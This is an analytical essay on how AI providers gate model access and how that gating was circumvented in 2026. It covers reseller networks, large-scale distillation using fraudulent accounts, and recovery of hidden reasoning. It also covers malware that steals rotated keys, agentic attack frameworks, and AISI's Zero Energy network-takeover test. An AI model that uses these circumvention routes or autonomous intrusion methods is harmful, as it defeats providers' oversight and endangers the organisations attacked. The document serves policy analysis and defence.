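Biology cases in Anthropic's September publication show how resale can weaken a provider's other access controls. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company offers no service. They banned the accounts and had partners take down the relay servers, but the operator was back within days. The operator also arranged for more permissive models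 to handle requests that Claude would refuse.

The content restrictions had worked, at least for Claude, even though the location restrictions had failed. In another case, a researcher in an unsupported region spent weeks planning bird flu experiments, but the classifiers kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models, which were of limited help. Anthropic did not accuse any of these scientists of intending harm, which is part of the difficulty. The company thinks it is safest to offer such abilities to vetted users, but resellers hide the information that vetting depends on.

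### Distillation needs only the answers

Closing accounts does less to stop distillation than to stop an attacker running an agent, who needs access for as long as the attack lasts. A company distilling a model can no longer collect answers once its accounts are closed, but it can still train on those it already has. The answers can come from any account and in any order, and most of the requests look like ordinary programming work.

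In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. Accounts belonging to DeepSeek, one of the three, shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign by MiniMax, another of the three, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

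In June Anthropic told US senators about a larger campaign by people affiliated with Alibaba, and in September it published figures for several companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
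| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total; ran a resale service through a shell company |
| SenseTime | Not named | No total; bought transcripts from data vendors |

Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, according to Anthropic. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days. Anthropic thought one Moonshot customer was probably linked to the Chinese military. That customer was analysing surveillance footage of a single person and believed it was using Moonshot's Kimi. These customers therefore got around Anthropic's access restrictions without knowing it.

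TechInformed reported that none of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly by the time of publication. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3, and argued that distillation was common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). After US agencies repeated the accusations in September, the ministry called them groundless and a sign of American "anxiety and double standards" (Associated Press, 2026). Distillation is a standard technique, which Anthropic uses on its own models. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model through false accounts and against the seller's terms.

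Anthropic gathered nearly all of these figures from its own traffic, which outsiders can't examine. It competes with the companies it accused, and it presented the campaigns as a further reason for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. It was also preparing to sell shares, and investors would want to know whether rivals could cheaply copy its models, a question Fortune (2026) raised in June.

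The American government's account offers some support but has problems. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies, including StepFun, which Anthropic had not named. The agencies wrote that by mid-2025 DeepSeek had distilled several American models to train its R1 and V3 models, but two of the models they listed, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out later that year. They also wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, when Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in all. That was enough time to collect millions of answers, but not to build most of a model on them.

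It is also unclear how much the copying improved a company's model, because the number of exchanges only measures how much the company collected. Anthropic wrote that, in its own research, distilled models gained dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when few of the exchanges were about those subjects, but it gave no measurements. If this is right, filtering out dangerous questions is not enough to stop those abilities from spreading. A distilled model also lacks the original's safeguards, and its developer may publish the weights.

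### What identity checks change

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government ID and a live photo of their face. Two months later, the suspension of Fable 5 led many people to expect stricter checks across the industry. InfoStealers' *The Pulling of Mythos Offline* argued that such checks would not stop criminals. One reason was account takeover, which Avivah Litan had warned about in 2025. Hudson Rock, the company behind the article, had found over 30,000 stolen corporate credentials related to OpenAI. Criminals also trade verified accounts, stolen passports and fake video of faces, and cryptocurrency exchanges have required identity documents for years without keeping criminals out.

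Hudson Rock sells information about stolen credentials, and its figure doesn't show how many of those credentials still worked. But the cases of stolen keys support its main point. The article also warned that providers would accumulate passports and face scans, which thieves could use to pass another company's identity check. A stolen face scan would be much harder to deal with than a stolen password, because customers can't easily change their faces.

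Qian pointed out that the trade in verified identities also affects people who have never used Claude. When fake documents fail, agents recruit real people in poorer countries to complete the identity check. Scans from Cambodia and Kenya had already sold for under $30 on the black market around Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises. Someone who buys a verified identity to use Claude can later use it to open a bank account for fraud, and the person whose face was scanned may be held responsible for the crime.

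The usual reply is that a check doesn't have to stop everyone if it makes accounts more expensive and shortens their use. Suppose a verified identity costs $30. An account that lasts a month then costs $1 a day, but one that the provider closes after a day costs $30 a day. At that rate, a reseller must spend $30,000 a day to keep 1,000 accounts running. Identity checks and quick detection therefore work much better together than either does alone.

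This would hurt a reseller with small margins, but it would matter much less to the customers a provider most wants to exclude. At $30 each, 25,000 identities would cost $750,000, which is little to a company training a leading model. An extortionist who demands $75,000 or more may need only one account. The greater inconvenience for them is losing that account during an attack, or having the provider link it to their previous one.

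Resold access has so far cost less than official access, partly because providers and cloud companies offer free credits and flat-rate plans that resellers can sell on cheaply. The low price is therefore weaker evidence against the checks than it appears. An identity check that allowed each person one free trial would directly reduce the discount, even if it stopped few determined criminals.

In 2023, Microsoft seized the infrastructure of a group in Vietnam that had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them to other criminals. Fraudulent sign-ups then fell by about 60%, according to Microsoft, which did not state how long the drop lasted. These were general Microsoft accounts, not AI accounts. Still, the drop suggests that disrupting a large supplier can greatly reduce the number of false accounts without ending the trade.

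Checks also burden honest users. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes frequent complaints on Chinese social media about suspensions without warning. Anthropic limits the burden by asking for documents only in some cases, such as when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. This leaves fewer passports to steal than checking everyone would, but an account that attracts no suspicion may never be checked.

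### Countermeasures against shared and false accounts

Anthropic now tries to trace a group of suspicious accounts to one organisation before banning them, instead of closing them one at a time. There is good evidence that this helps the company understand a campaign, but much less evidence that it stops the campaign. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Two requests with the same payment details or network address may therefore come from unrelated customers of the same reseller.

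Per-account limits do little against anyone who has thousands of accounts. Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that the campaign Anthropic described to the senators used about 25,000 accounts to make 28.8 million exchanges in 45 days. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which one programmer with an agent could exceed in an hour. Even at Alibaba's later peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day from 3,500 accounts, the average was about 860 per account, while Anthropic's lowest paid tier allowed 50 requests a minute, or 72,000 a day.

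The US agencies recommended looking at patterns of use instead, such as new accounts that immediately run at their maximum, or subscriptions that produce as much traffic as a whole business. They offered no test of how many honest heavy users this would wrongly flag. Spending limits are more useful against key theft. A customer who caps a key at $50 a day can lose no more than that to a thief each day and may notice the theft sooner, but a patient attacker can stay under the cap.

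Okta recommends requiring a passkey at sign-up. A passkey is a login secret that is stored on the user's device and is hard for a seller to copy or hand over in bulk. Okta had not seen passkeys in any of the sign-up fraud it tracked. That is weak evidence, because fraudsters have little reason to learn to beat passkeys while most services don't require them, and Okta sells the technology. Okta conceded that a passkey won't stop a determined person from opening an account.

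Okta also wants providers to replace permanent API keys with tokens that soon expire. Anthropic already requires approved security organisations to change their keys weekly. A weekly change would have cut the three weeks of attacks with one victim's key to one week, unless the attackers could get the new key. Anthropic found that some attackers could get replacements by using malicious software that posed as AI tools, stayed on victims' computers and stole each new login after the old one stopped working.

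A provider also has to supervise the companies that resell its models. After Anthropic banned the biology platform in May, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners whose agreements prevented Anthropic from storing the traffic. Anthropic has tightened its checks on start-ups, schools and security researchers, whose special accounts resellers had often exploited. Cloud companies also give free credits, and Okta reported apparent abuse of them to Amazon and Google. It is not known how much these steps reduced resale.

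OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. This helps when a customer spreads requests over several providers. Information from other companies helped Anthropic identify some of the campaigns it described in February. But sharing works best when the companies want to exclude the same customers, and these companies only partly agree on whom to exclude. The same report cites the Financial Times's finding that OpenAI and Google lawfully serve Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Anthropic's ownership rule would exclude those subsidiaries.

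A provider can also counter distillation by making its model's answers less useful for training. Anthropic shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, and it uses classifiers like the one it strengthened for Fable 5. Several companies found ways to recover the full reasoning anyway. The US agencies went further and advised providers to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. A wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers without being told, which is harder to notice and appeal than a refusal.

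Zhipu's case is the clearest sign that safeguards can discourage distillation. Its staff tried to distil Fable 5's hacking skills but gave up when the cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic then saw them switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Zhipu could still get much of what it wanted from them.

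Uren doubts that the US government can do much about the resale market, because too many people profit from it. He thinks penalties on named companies are more promising. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, is more hopeful about pursuing the resellers and argues that the US government already has the tools to do it. Export controls are a poor fit for distillation. The former export official Kevin Wolf told Fortune, "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model". Trade penalties are available, but their use depends on wider relations with China. In June the US government was about to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List, but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

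## September to December 2026: attacks with open models and the time that gating buys

An attacker who can't get an account with Anthropic or OpenAI can buy resold access or download an open-weight model. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) linked both to a rise in attacks.

There had been little sign of such a rise two months earlier. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned that the newest AI could transform hacking and defence within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had observed a comparable increase in attacks by 22 September. David Chismon, an NCSC chief technology officer, expected such an increase because attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. An attacker loses little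 if an agent crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital risks an outage if it lets an agent reconfigure its network.

### What the NCSC saw

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used "agentic offensive frameworks" (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*). These are ready-made programs, originally intended for authorised security tests, that take an agent through the steps of a break-in. The user chooses which model the framework calls.

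*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents tried one weakness after another across an organisation's internet-facing services. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold from which an agent or a person could continue the attack.

None of the weaknesses were new, and the agents used tools that a typical attacker already had. The NCSC thought the frameworks helped attackers by working faster than people, searching exhaustively, learning immediately from failures and costing little to run. An exposed key that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes. The agency believed ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy and easy to detect, though later frameworks may be stealthier.

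Artex was the framework that attracted the most attention. Attackers reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). On 5 December the FBI warned more broadly that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek.

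The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to the frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". It did not say how many attacks used open models and how many used resellers. The difference matters because a provider can close a reseller's accounts but can't do anything about a downloaded model. Victims can often recognise a framework from its traffic, but usually can't tell which model it was using. A provider might find resold access in its own records, but an open-weight model on a private machine leaves no record with any provider. Investigators would probably have to seize the attackers' computers to measure the split.

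### Japan's breach reports

Japan's privacy regulator published monthly counts of personal data breaches caused by unauthorised access in 個人情報保護委員会's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026).

| Month of 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October, to the 16th | 830 | 51.9 |

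The daily rate of reports in early October was about five times September's, but one attack can produce more than one report. If someone breaks into a contractor that holds a company's customer data, both the contractor and the company may report it. The counts are preliminary and leave out industries such as finance and telecommunications, which report through other ministries.

A few attacks on shared suppliers could account for much of October's jump in reports. On 13 November someone attacked KARTE, a service run by the company Plaid, and the breach affected about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each had filed a report, that one attack would have produced more reports than the regulator received from April to mid-October. Breaches themselves also increased. The same article cites a survey by MM Research Institute that counted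 52 at cloud services for businesses in November, compared with fewer than ten a month until the summer.

The regulator's figures do not mention AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people using AI tools, but cites no source or evidence for this. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* reported concern in October that hackers were using AI developed in China. This is plausible, since the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the article does not name the model used in any particular attack. The Japanese figures are therefore good evidence that breaches increased, but weak evidence about the cause. The NCSC's account is better evidence that agents were involved because it comes from people who handle incidents, but it includes no counts.

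### Zero Energy

A week after its post about the attacks, the NCSC published another, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The post was a response to a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the group that had watched Mythos Preview take over a simulated company network in April.

That network was small and weakly defended, and AISI had built in a route for the models to find. AISI's new simulation, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The test measures whether a model can find its own way into a network that people have tried to secure, according to the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

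The table gives the results reported by Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

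Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which would still be very high. The larger uncertainty is how well the simulation represents a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that nobody was watching the network for intruders and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In a monitored network, defenders would have plenty of time to notice an agent that works for 15 hours.

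At the prices Anthropic charged its Glasswing partners, one takeover of the easier network in April would have cost about $8,000 to $42,000. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that each attempt used its full budget of tokens. Even so, the $168 cost of taking over a harder network suggests that price is no longer much of an obstacle to anyone who can use such a model without its safeguards.

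The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". It advised exposing fewer systems to the internet and patching within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

### Who could use these models

Both Astra models were on public sale by December, with standard safeguards for ordinary customers. Only organisations with Daybreak Red, OpenAI's highest level of cyber access, get fewer refusals. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do.

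Gating may be why the autumn attacks were less sophisticated than what models did in the test. The models in the test found their own routes through a well-secured network, whereas the agents in the attacks the NCSC described used ordinary tools on weaknesses that organisations should already have fixed. If criminals could use GPT-6.2 Astra freely, some of them would probably attack harder and more valuable targets.

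But there are other explanations. GPT-6.2 Astra had been available for only about a week when the NCSC described the attacks. Criminals may not have needed a better model while so many easy targets remained. And the NCSC might not yet have known about attacks quiet enough to get past good defences. The early evidence would therefore look much the same whether or not gating had worked.

AISI also did not test how well OpenAI's safeguards resist jailbreaks. An attacker who found a reliable jailbreak would get much of the capability that AISI measured. But they would have to keep it working through hours of requests from an account that OpenAI can monitor, which is harder than getting one forbidden answer.

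### How far open-weight models trail

An ability stays behind a provider's safeguards only until someone publishes a model that has it. Estimates of how long that takes differ. In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it put the average lag at about three months. The following January, it used the same index to estimate that Chinese models had been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. The open-closed and Chinese-American comparisons cover different models, since some of the best open-weight models before 2025 came from Meta, an American company. All three estimates predate the cyber models of 2026.

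The US government's testers at CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in September 2025. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. How many months a gap in scores represents depends on how fast scores are rising. A 20-point gap amounts to ten months if the leading models gain two percentage points a month on a test, but only two months if they gain ten.

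The choice of tasks affects the measured gap between open and closed models even more. AISLE found that small open models could recognise some of the flaws Mythos Preview had found, which suggests almost no gap on the easier parts of the work. The gap could be large on Zero Energy, because even GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but AISI tested only OpenAI's models and so has no figure for the gap. An average over many benchmarks can hide these differences between tasks.

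People also disagree about whether open-weight models are as good as their scores. A developer that trains on answers from another company's model, or on problems similar to those in public tests, can raise its scores without improving as much on unfamiliar work. Such work includes a long break-in at an unfamiliar company, so benchmarks may understate the gap between open-weight and closed models. They may also overstate it, because they usually test a model as its developer published it, and an attacker can train an open-weight model further on hacking.

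Most comparisons start from the day a company releases a model, but developers use their best models internally before then. Counting from the day a model first had an ability would make the lag longer. However, defenders outside the company can use that time only once they get access to the model or at least learn what is coming.

Epoch AI forecast that a leading model would match Mythos Preview around November 2026. If open-weight models are three to seven months behind the leading models, one would match it between February and June 2027, or 10 to 14 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This rough estimate assumes that the general lag also applies to hacking, and it ignores the wide uncertainty around the November date.

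### Why capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain this pattern in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Training a model to a given level of ability costs less as chips get cheaper for the same performance and developers find ways to train equally good models with less computing. More people can then afford to train a model at that level (the "access effect"), and everyone can train a better model for the same money (the "performance effect").

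Suppose a model that can break into a certain kind of network costs $100 million to train, and the cost falls to a third each year. After two years it costs about $11 million, and after four years about $1.2 million. A single developer could keep the ability to itself at first, but many companies and some criminal groups could eventually afford to train such a model. A developer that still spends $100 million after two years gets nine times as much effective computing as at the start, and will probably have a much better model than the newcomers.

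The largest developers therefore tend to discover dangerous abilities first. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that these companies should test their models for such abilities and share what they learn, while governments prepare for the abilities to become widely available. Gating is a way to control the first period, when few organisations have the ability. Distillation and theft can shorten that period by letting others avoid part of the cost of development, and publishing the weights ends it almost at once.

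Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argued against trying to withhold an ability permanently, because as it gets cheaper to develop, governments would have to control ever smaller amounts of computing and watch ever more people. She preferred to use the time before an ability spreads to prepare society for it. For hacking, that mostly means finding and fixing weaknesses.

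### What a delay is worth

How much the buffer helps depends on how fast people make repairs. If the number of exposed systems halves every h months, the share still exposed after t months is

0.5^(t/h).

If an ability stays gated for 6 months, 25% of the systems are still exposed when the ability spreads if the number of exposed systems halves every 3 months, and 71% are if it halves every 12 months.

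| Time gated | Still exposed, half-life 3 months | Still exposed, half-life 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 84% |
| 6 months | 25% | 71% |
| 12 months | 6% | 50% |
| 24 months | 0.4% | 25% |

Faster repair can help more than a longer delay. For the slow group, doubling the gated period from 6 to 12 months reduces exposure from 71% to 50%. Halving the repair time from 12 to 6 months, with the gated period still at 6 months, has the same effect and also helps against every later model. An organisation may also find it easier to patch faster than to persuade every AI developer to wait.

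Real organisations vary, so the average is misleading. If half of all systems have a half-life of 3 months and half have one of 12 months, 28% are still exposed after a year, and nearly nine in ten of those have the 12-month half-life. The systems still exposed when an ability spreads will tend to be those whose owners have no security staff, or old equipment that is hard to update.

The calculation also assumes that repairs start immediately. Defenders can't start until they know what to fix, so withholding a model from everyone may waste much of the time gained. If defenders get access two months into a six-month period, the fast group has 40% of its systems exposed at the end instead of 25%. This is the main argument for giving vetted defenders early access to a model.

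Some repairs are very slow. By November, open-source maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. If they had received all the reports in April, patching half of the flaws would take about three years at that rate. Many reports came later, so the true pace is faster. The record rate of patching since June is more encouraging, although it may partly reflect a high number of newly discovered flaws.

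Over the 10 to 14 months estimated above for Mythos Preview's abilities, a half-life of 12 months would leave 45 to 56% of systems exposed, while a half-life of 3 months would leave 4 to 10%. Gating could therefore be very valuable for a company that patches quickly but do little for one that doesn't, even with the same warning.

### Do access controls fail once models are widely available?

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argued in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that access controls "fall apart once models become widely available". They pointed out that open-weight models lack restrictions, and that a gated model can leak or someone else can reproduce it. Restricting one model then does little to reduce misuse overall.

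Zhuo and colleagues had in mind an attacker who wants money, has technical skill and lacks staff. Such an attacker doesn't need a very good agent. The best one they listed scored only 12.5% on CVE-bench, a test of attack skills. Suppose an open-weight agent costs $20 to run against each target and succeeds once in 500 attempts. Each successful break-in then costs $10,000 on average, while the smallest ransom demand in the extortion campaign of August 2025 was $75,000. Small organisations that were never worth a skilled person's time then become worth attacking.

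Supporters of gating can reply that the newest capabilities matter most. Leading developers keep producing capabilities that open-weight models lack, so a provider can keep attackers some months behind even though it can't stop older capabilities from spreading. Defenders with the newest model can look for the flaws that attackers will be able to find next. Pilz, Heim and Brown's performance effect supports the idea that such a lead can last.

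For ordinary targets, the autumn attacks support Zhuo and colleagues. Attackers had cheap models that were good enough to exploit neglected weaknesses, and restrictions on the strongest models did not prevent the rise in attacks. A better gate on GPT-6.2 Astra could not have prevented much of it either, since the attackers did not seem to need that model's abilities. The reply to Zhuo and colleagues is stronger for well-defended targets. GPT-5.6 Sol failed at Zero Energy every time and its successors succeeded every time, so a lag of one generation can take an attacker from complete success to none.

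So the disagreement is partly about which victims to worry about. Gating the newest model does little to protect a small clinic with an unpatched server, because attackers can break in with an old model. It gives more protection to a power company that patches promptly, until attackers get a model that can find a new way in. But the power company may depend on suppliers whose servers are as poorly patched as the clinic's. Zhuo and colleagues expected attackers to enter through weak systems and then move into more sensitive ones, which would reduce the benefit of the company's own precautions.

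The reply also depends on defenders being able to use their lead. Chismon's point that organisations are slower than attackers to adopt AI counts against this. If a company takes a year to approve an AI security tool, it gains nothing from six months of exclusive access.

Zhuo and colleagues accept some gating. They want researchers to build strong hacking agents so that defenders can anticipate attacks, but to keep those agents inside audited test networks. Defenders outside those networks would get separate agents that had learned from the results and could only defend. That requires someone to control access to the stronger agents, at least until attackers develop their own.

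### Gates on hosted open models

A company that hosts an open-weight model can apply the same gates as any other provider. When Microsoft began offering DeepSeek's R1 model on its Azure cloud in January 2025, it turned on its own content filter by default, though customers could opt out.

A host could even train its own version of Anthropic's cheap probe, because it can read the activations of any open-weight model it runs. The low cost matters because hosts compete largely on price.

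If 19 of 20 hosts screen requests well, an attacker can still use the twentieth. Agreement among the large hosts would have some value, because an attacker avoiding them would have to find a less reliable service or rent a server and set up the model. But renting a server is not expensive. If one with eight chips costs $20 an hour, the 15 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed for Zero Energy would cost $300.

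Even if the company renting out that server ran the light identity checks that Egan and Heim suggested, it would normally see only that the chips were busy. Host-level screening therefore works best against people who want convenience and against attacks too large for a few rented machines.

### Weights tied to approved hardware

A developer could also let customers hold a copy of a model that runs only on approved machines. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released an open standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. It is meant for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure, such as a cloud that keeps data inside one country. Normally the developer has only a contract to rely on after it hands over the weights.

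Under OPAQUE's standard the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine passes a check, which Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes:

1. The program that will run the model asks a key broker, a service that holds the decryption key, for a challenge that works only once.
2. The machine's processor, and its AI chip if the developer requires it, produces signed evidence about the hardware and the exact software running on it. The evidence includes the challenge, so nobody can reuse an old reply.
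3. The broker checks the signatures, whether anyone has revoked them and how recent they are.
4. If everything matches the developer's conditions, the broker sends the decryption key in a form that only that program can open. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The developer can withdraw access if the conditions change. The check covers software as well as chips, so the developer could in principle approve only software that includes its safety classifier and keeps a log. A customer who removed the classifier would fail the check the next time they started the model. The developer would therefore keep some of a provider's control over a model that runs on someone else's computers.

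The standard is still at an early stage. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public demonstration uses made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 tests check whether the code follows the rules but skip the cryptographic check of the AI chip, so a developer would have to test the actual machines separately.

Physical access is a more serious problem. Researchers have extracted secret keys from chips of this kind, and the broker can't tell a signature made with a stolen key from a genuine one. A customer who owns the machine has plenty of time to try, and needs to succeed only once to get an unencrypted copy of the weights. The method is therefore better suited to a customer with a reputation to lose than to a hostile state.

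Hardware checks can't help with models that are already public, because anyone who has downloaded the weights has no reason to exchange them for an encrypted version. They could reduce future open releases only if developers that now publish their weights distributed encrypted copies instead. Those developers would lose some of the users who chose an open model because nobody could switch it off.
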